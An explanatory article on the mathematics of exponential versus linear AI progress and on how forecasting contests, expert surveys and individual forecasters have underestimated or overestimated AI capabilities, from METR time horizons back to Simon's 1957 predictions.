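# Why forecasts of AI progress turn out too slow or too fast

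## What does it mean to call AI progress exponential?

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when. Since 2019, the best language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and now also write software and operate computers, have improved along fairly smooth curves on several measures, giving forecasters unusually regular data. Researchers take most of these measurements with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Yet experts, experienced forecasters and AI companies have often been wrong, some by expecting too little progress and some by expecting too much.

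Much of the argument about these misses concerns the word "exponential". People who expect rapid change say that AI progress is exponential, while sceptics reply that it is linear or will soon flatten. In ordinary speech the word means little more than "very fast", but in mathematics it describes the shape of a growth curve, and exponential growth can be slow. A savings account that pays 2% a year grows exponentially and takes 35 years to double.

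### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

Linear growth adds a constant amount in each equal stretch of time *t*:

y(t) = a + b·t

Here *a* is the starting value and *b* the amount that each unit of time adds. Exponential growth multiplies by a constant factor instead:

y(t) = a · 2^(t/T)

*T* is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Logistic growth, the standard form of the S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling *L*:

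y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The constant *k* sets the steepness, and *t₀* is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Long before *t₀*, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the formula is approximately L·e^(k(t − t₀)). The early part of an S-curve therefore looks just like exponential growth.

Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives

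log y = log a + (log 2 / T) · t

which has the form of the linear one. This is why people who study growth like logarithmic scales, on which equal distances stand for equal factors, so that the step from 1 minute to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. On such a scale an exponential is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper. Linear growth bends over and looks as if it were tiring. A logistic curve starts straight and then levels off. If the line bends upwards, the doubling time itself is getting shorter, and the growth is super-exponential.

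Two readings are enough to compute a doubling time. If a quantity rises from y₁ to y₂ over a period Δt, its doubling time is T = Δt · log 2 / log(y₂/y₁). With *T* in months, the yearly growth factor is 2^(12/T). The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that a doubling time of seven months gives a yearly factor of about 3.3. A doubling time of three and a half months gives nearly 11. Halving the doubling time doubles the slope on a logarithmic chart and squares the yearly factor, so "twice as fast" greatly understates the change.

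### The time horizon

The best-known exponential in the field is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Single benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and they share no common unit, so Kwa, West and colleagues graded tasks by how long they take people.

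The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, making more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers defined a task's length, *t*, as the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, and estimated it for tasks with no timed attempts.

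AI models then tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and every run counted as a success or a failure. For each model the researchers fitted a curve to the record:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where *p* is the probability of success and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function again, this time with task length in the place of the calendar. The fit finds the two numbers, *h* and *β*, that best match the model's successes and failures. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the difference of the logarithms is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So *h* is the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time, and that is its time horizon.

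The other number, *β*, measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. If we take five times as typical, *β* is about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). Because the curve is symmetric, the same model still completes one in five of the tasks that are five times as long as its 50% horizon.

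METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that lists its current figures, describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long an AI works. It adds that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR (2026), a January note by one of the original paper's main authors, who often saw the measure misread, repeated the point. The chance of success also varies from task to task, even when the overall figure is 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

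The last step is to plot log *h* against each model's release date and draw a straight line through the points. A straight line for log *h* means that *h* grows exponentially, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) explain in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, rising from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Later estimates, and those for recent years alone, give shorter doubling times.

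In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, new estimates based on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from these estimates. OpenAI made the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 4.1 |
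| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 7.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 (entry in METR's chart) | at least 16 hours | at least 8.1 |

The rows are not fully comparable because METR corrected an error in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The January figures predate the correction. The figure for Opus 4.6 is the corrected one, down from the 14.5 hours first reported, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Mythos Preview has only a lower bound because METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

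### One year ahead, computed two ways

Between February and November 2025, the horizon in METR's January table rose from 60 minutes to 320. Suppose a forecaster in November 2025 had only these two numbers and wanted to predict the horizon a year later.

The horizon grew by 260 minutes in nine months, or about 29 minutes a month. If that growth is linear, another twelve months add 347 minutes, and the forecast is 667 minutes, or roughly 11 hours. If it is exponential, the horizon multiplied by 5.3 in nine months, which is a doubling time of 3.7 months. Twelve more months multiply it by 5.3^(12/9), or 9.3, and the forecast is about 50 hours. Both calculations fit both data points exactly, but their forecasts differ by a factor of four and a half after one year, and the gap keeps widening.

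The exponential forecast is also more sensitive to errors in the readings, because an error in the growth factor compounds. If the later reading were 20% lower, the largest reduction in METR's correction, and the earlier one were unchanged, the linear forecast would drop from 11 hours to just under 9, and the exponential forecast from 50 hours to about 30.

The linear forecast proved too low within three months: in February 2026, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, already more than the forecast for that November. METR has since added much longer tasks to its suite and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that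 take a person about a working week, or some 40 hours, and that the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 40-hour figure is second-hand and comes from a changed set of tasks, so it can't precisely test the 50-hour forecast, but it is far above the linear forecast of 11 hours.

### How the scale decides the shape

The time horizon is one measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data on AI, publishes another, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) developed the approach, which resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's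 slope. Epoch estimates all three together from benchmark results alone. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. Going from 140 to 150 points raises a model's expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

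The best ECI scores have risen since 2024 by a roughly constant number of points a year. That is linear growth, over the very period in which the time horizon multiplied. There is no contradiction, and a little algebra shows why. METR's formula can be rewritten in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Epoch's formula gives odds of e^(α(C − D)). This has the same structure as METR's formula, with *C* in place of log *h* and *D* in place of log *t*. METR reports *h* itself, while Epoch reports something like its logarithm. Epoch could publish e^C instead without changing the fit to any benchmark score, and its index would then grow exponentially.

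According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points on the ECI appeared to correspond roughly to one doubling of the time horizon when the index came out. A horizon that doubles every four months, and so grows eightfold in a year, would then go with a gain of 15 points a year. That yearly gain may no longer be constant. The blogger thezvi discusses METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI). By thezvi's summary, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. If such a change lasted, the ECI would rise more steeply and the horizon would double in less time.

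Growth by a constant factor also makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Time in minutes has one, but the ECI does not, because Epoch chose its anchors for convenience. GPT-5's score of 150 therefore does not make it 15% more capable than a model that scores 130. The index can show whether models are gaining points faster than they used to, but not how many times more capable one model is than another.

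Even a ratio of time horizons, which compares how long tasks take people, may not show how much harder one task is than another. The newsletter Understanding AI observed that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, because the tasks took people three hours rather than two seconds. That ratio is correct for human working time. But in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

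Scores in percent can't keep growing exponentially, because they stop at 100. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* made this case against Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School who had drawn exponential curves through scores on four benchmarks. On GDPval, which compares AI with human experts, Mollick's curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026. At that rate it would have crossed 100% around 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, where scores already ran from about 12% to 94%, the curve lay above the scores of all eight of the latest models. An S-curve fits such data better, as the post argues.

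The post is wrong to treat the S-curves as evidence that AI itself is slowing down. Even if models' ECI rises by the same number of points every year, Epoch's formula turns that steady rise into a logistic curve on every benchmark, flat at first, steepest where capability equals difficulty, and flat again near the top. The curve levels off because the test has a maximum score, so charts of percentages do not show whether progress is exponential or has stopped being so. Ge and colleagues, who doubt the exponential reading of METR's data, agree that settling the question requires a measure with no upper limit.

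Some commentators drop the word "exponential" for a different reason. In their view AI gets better with the logarithm of the resources that go into it, such as computing power, while the resources themselves grow exponentially. Write capability as C = c + m·log R, and let the resources *R* grow as R₀·e^(gt). The logarithm undoes the exponential:

C = (c + m·log R₀) + m·g·t

Capability then rises linearly with time. On this view, slower growth in computing power would slow progress but not stop it. If resources grew at a third of the present rate, improvements that took two and a half years would take seven and a half. Cheaper chips would allow some growth even after budgets levelled off.

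This view is compatible with the exponential trend in METR's chart, because if *C* behaves like log *h*, the same assumptions give a horizon that grows exponentially. Its proponents offer it as a loose picture rather than a measured law, but it does imply, whatever the units, that each further step of the same size requires a constant multiple of the resources that the last one required. Progress then depends on somebody continuing to pay for growing resources. One reply is that economic value is the scale that matters, and that it is growing exponentially. That may be true, but sales of most successful new products also grow exponentially in their early years, whatever happens to their quality.

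### The date at which a task is done

Changing a chart's units can turn a curve into a straight line, but it doesn't change when models reached a given level. The longest time horizon in METR's series passed eight hours, the length of that trading-tool task, between November 2025 and February 2026. The crossing falls between the same two releases whether the chart uses minutes, doublings or any other unit that keeps the models in the same order.

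Scale still matters to a forecaster because people extend trends with straight lines, and a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Forecasts therefore have to be compared by the dates they predict. Extrapolating from the same two 2025 readings, the horizon reaches a 40-hour working week in November 2031 if it grows by 29 minutes a month, and in October 2026 if it doubles every 3.7 months. The linear and exponential forecasts are thus five years apart, and the reports of METR's November update put the event at the early end of that range.

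Such a date holds only for the kind of task the forecaster named and the stated rate of success. METR bases its time horizon on software tasks that a program can check. The November update also included work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff found none of the designs useful. Extrapolating the time horizon does not show when models will produce useful designs.

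## Which forecasts were too slow, and by how much?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest to predict how well AI systems would do on four benchmarks. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems without answer choices, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

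For June 2022 the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, up from 6.9% when the contest began, but the record was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the record was about 68%. They had also given probability distributions, and Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) shows that they had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

The forecast for MATH was three years too slow. The same forecasters had predicted slightly more than 50% for June 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised at how high that was. The error in percentage points is harder to judge, because Google released its Minerva model's 50.3% result on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Steinhardt had set the deadline at 29 June, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, but the three-year gap would hardly have changed.

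The forecasts for the other two benchmarks were off by less. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos. It was somewhat slower than predicted on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system can recognise objects in small pictures altered to fool it.

Hypermind may have made the forecasters look worse than they were, since it limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record who took part, estimated in a comment under Steinhardt's post that there was a 40% chance the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range without the limit. But he thought the MATH result of 50.3% would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, around $2,500 to forecast the 2026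 MATH score without such a limit. Its members gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%, even with four more years to go.

Steinhardt suspected that machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had thought the MATH forecasts were aggressive, and when his group released the dataset, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were far too hard for any existing system. But nobody had recorded researchers' forecasts in advance. A year later, after some experts had made formal predictions, he changed his mind about how well they forecast.

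By then he had also published his own forecasts. In July 2022 he listed the improvements he expected on MATH over the next year, such as larger models and more mathematical training text, and estimated how many points they would add. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares his forecasts with the records in June 2023, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Their median forecast for MATH was 76.3%, with the middle half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5% (*What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*), so the result was a little below what they expected.

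Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models would already have given 74.2%. Forecasters who had followed the field closely adjusted to the surprise of 2022 within a year, and some of them forecast too high on MATH.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

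Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a much broader exercise. Some were superforecasters, chosen for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments, and others were experts in the relevant fields. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for school pupils.

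| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters gave the four outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts gave them 24.6%. Events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so no single row is strong evidence of poor forecasting. The four outcomes are also not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so it is fairer to count them as one large miss than as four. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

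The experts may also have done better partly because they had more recent information. Minerva appeared during the tournament's first round. In that round the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, just above what Minerva had already scored. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round, but *AI Forecasting Two Years In* found that these were still lower than those of the experts, whose median was 80%. Steinhardt thought that the superforecasters might have run out of time in the first round, or that the experts knew about Minerva sooner.

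The participants were too optimistic about two other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity by 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were further off than the superforecasters in both cases, whereas on AI they were closer.

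The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that a quantity will stay where it is and the other that its current trend will continue. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It was slightly ahead of the "no change" rule, though that lead is uncertain, and it did not beat the trend rule.

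The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, so the result doesn't support the conclusion that AI forecasters should just extend the trend line. Many questions were about unlikely events, which then did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting "no change" gets nearly all such questions right. On MATH, the same prediction would have done worse than the experts, who expected a large rise but still underestimated it.

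Extending the trend would also have given unreliable forecasts on MATH. The record rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022, and a straight line through those two scores passes 100% within another year. The actual score in June 2023 was 69.6%. A forecaster who measured the trend the day before Minerva reached 50.3% would have found almost no growth.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

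AI Digest, a site that publishes explanations of AI, asked its readers to forecast AI developments in 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 usable responses, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Most respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The respondents were inclined to expect fast progress, and their median forecasts on the benchmarks were mostly close. The table combines the results that Epoch AI published after 2025 ended.

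| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is an expert's reference solution | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real problems in software projects | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
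| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect largely because most forecasters had just seen the largest jump in scores when they answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported its score halfway through the survey. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 forecasters on the final leaderboard answered after the announcement.

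On OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded an outcome of 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close. It later corrected the figure to 72.6%, which doubles the shortfall to more than 12 points. For Cybench, the survey gave 35% as the best score to date, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. That error could explain part of the 20-point miss. From the written explanations, Epoch AI suspected that the Cybench forecasts were also too low because some people stressed how hard the tasks were without extending the trend, and others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on a hacking test.

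Scores on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, fell short of the forecast. Respondents had argued that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, suited its tasks, that companies tuned their models for it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was slightly puzzled by the shortfall.

The largest underestimate was of annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Respondents expected it to grow 3.4-fold from the figure in the survey, but that figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Growth of 3.4-fold from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth,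 which was nearly fivefold.

Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate one of its models as a high risk for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts this as having happened. However, OpenAI changed its risk categories during the year, and Binksmith and colleagues had earlier expected to leave the question undecided.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made one-year forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected them later.

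### The forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The survey again included questions on benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. By then the Forecasting Research Institute had set up a standing panel, LEAP, to track expert opinion from month to month. LEAP puts the same questions to 339 experts, a group of superforecasters and a sample of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

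In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

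The gap of several years looks somewhat smaller on closer inspection. As a reader of that article pointed out, the set had just 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each and three different ones in total. The forecast of 14% comes to about two problems. On such a small set, luck alone can change a score a lot. The usual 95% confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from about 15% to 58%. The institute also settles the question by the best score on any edition of the set, which favors lucky results. The forecast was too low, but one result on 15 problems isn't enough to tell by how many years.

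In a later round, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success for the end of the year. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's forecast was already too low, and the other two were less than half an hour above the new figure with more than seven months of the year left.

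The experts forecast growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, which implies doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original estimate for 2019 to early 2025, but the recent trend was much faster. With a doubling time of four months, the forecast would have been more than six hours.

The experts were even more cautious on a longer-range question, which asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. The horizon would have to double only every two and a half to three years or so to grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030. Medians for separate questions don't have to fit together exactly, but these two suggest that many experts expected the trend to slow sharply right after 2026.

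Progress had not slowed by late 2026. According to Faisal's account of METR's November update, recent models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. METR had earlier found the 80% horizon to be four to six times shorter. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is now about seven to ten hours. This rough estimate is at least twice what any of the three groups expected for the end of the year.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who has since joined METR, came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath and that her revenue forecast of $17 billion was much too low. On 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, she published her forecasts for the new year. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon on 31 December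 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

She had reached that number by extrapolating the trend. The horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a few hours because recent growth might be faster. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings she had forecast for the whole year had already happened.

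In early March, again on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and METR had few very long tasks, many with human working times that it had estimated rather than measured. She raised her forecast because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and because AI agents had built large, precisely specified programs that would take a person weeks or months.

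If the 40 hours reported in November is right, her January median of 24 hours was much too low, although the outcome is right at the edge of the range she gave. In March, after one surprising model, she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours, which so far is too high by a factor of two and a half. That comparison is loose, because her March estimate was for the sort of tasks METR used at the time, and she doubted that anyone would be able to measure it.

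Cotra had also forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from 154, and combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion. Both forecasts are for 31 December. Her January forecasts also covered ten concrete tasks, two in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one.

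In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored her forecasts early, as of 13 August, and judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI systems had finished Pokémon games and earned perfect marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and she had thought both likely. They had also found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. She counted this as meeting one of her unlikely forecasts "in spirit", though an AI might not yet be able to write the paper for a leading journal by itself. No AI had organised a wedding, and it was unclear whether one could organise a child's birthday party.

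That figure is Cotra's impression rather than a calculation, and she relied heavily on two AI models for help with the scoring. She also noted that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which favour AI. The differences between areas are better supported than the average. AI progress was far ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a little ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in video and practical organising. Her surprise about coding was widely shared. AI Futures Project, a group whose staff have tended to expect rapid progress, wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI coding agents had improved faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months.

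### Surveys about human-level AI

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will match people at everything, but repeated surveys show whether experts have come to think their earlier dates were too late. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. In 2022 the date was almost the same, 2060. By late 2023, little more than a year later, it had fallen by 13 years to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

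Yet changing the question moved the date much further than that year's news did. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for every human occupation becoming fully automatable. The second date is 69 years later, even though a machine that outperforms people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. The date for occupations had also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey.

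LEAP asks its panelists when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. Its definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. AI Digest's respondents had given 2030 for their own version of human-level AI. The two groups differ in outlook and answered different questions, so the 20-year gap can't be attributed to either difference alone.

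When a question asks how many panelists will agree on something, the predicted share is also easy to misreport as a probability. Someone may think rapid progress is only 30% likely and still expect nearly everyone on the panel to acknowledge it if it happens. After critics pointed out this kind of error in the presentation of an early LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

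## Which forecasts were too fast, and by how much?

Forecasts that were too fast failed in different ways. Some forecasters misjudged the rate of progress. Others were about right on how fast something measurable, such as computing power, would grow, but wrongly expected a much broader ability to come with it. Some used such loose terms that people still argue about whether their forecasts came true. Better data can correct a wrong rate, but forecasters can't tell from even extensive data about chess programs when a machine will be able to run an office.

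### The early forecasts

The best-known early forecasts in AI come from a banquet speech that Herbert Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, which he had prepared with Allen Newell. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements" about programs, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in a chapter on Simon.

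Chess took four times as long as forecast. In 1968 the strongest programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that collects AI predictions, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. A reasonable date for the theorem is 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for some sixty years. Both events came about thirty years late. The psychology forecast is hard to score because a "qualitative statement" about a program can cover almost any theory that treats thinking as information processing, and psychologists soon had many such theories.

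Simon and Newell based their forecasts on recent developments and the speed of research, as quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. The developments were few. Their Logic Theorist had proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic, and they had begun a chess program with Cliff Shaw. Someone who had read the articles about that program recalled laughing at the forecast because he knew too much about chess, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Simon and Newell still expected computers to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

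The forecasters were generalising from a first success. A program that goes from proving no theorems to proving 38 has improved quickly, but that speed does not show how much more progress is needed. When Deep Blue finally beat the world chess champion, the wider ability they had expected still did not arrive. Deep Blue won largely by searching some 200 million positions a second, which was of little use for anything but chess.

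Simon went further in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do (quoted in AGIRecord). That deadline passed in 1985, so the forecast is now 41 years overdue.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, is credited with a still bolder forecast. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, one that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. The forecast came after another first success, a robot named Shakey that found its way around a few specially prepared rooms and pushed blocks about. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, so the dates of 1973 to 1978 are weak evidence about his judgment. Better evidence comes from his textbook *Computation* (1967), which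 says that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence will be "substantially solved". Both "generation" and "substantially" are too vague to test precisely, but even if a generation is thirty years, the period ended in 1997.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had an actual trend to extrapolate, the falling price of computing. In *Mind Children* (1988) he compared the human retina with computer programs that do similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated that matching it would take 10 trillion operations a second. From the price trend, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. The first date was, if anything, too late. Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed for some $5 million in 2003, but nobody could make it think like a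 person.

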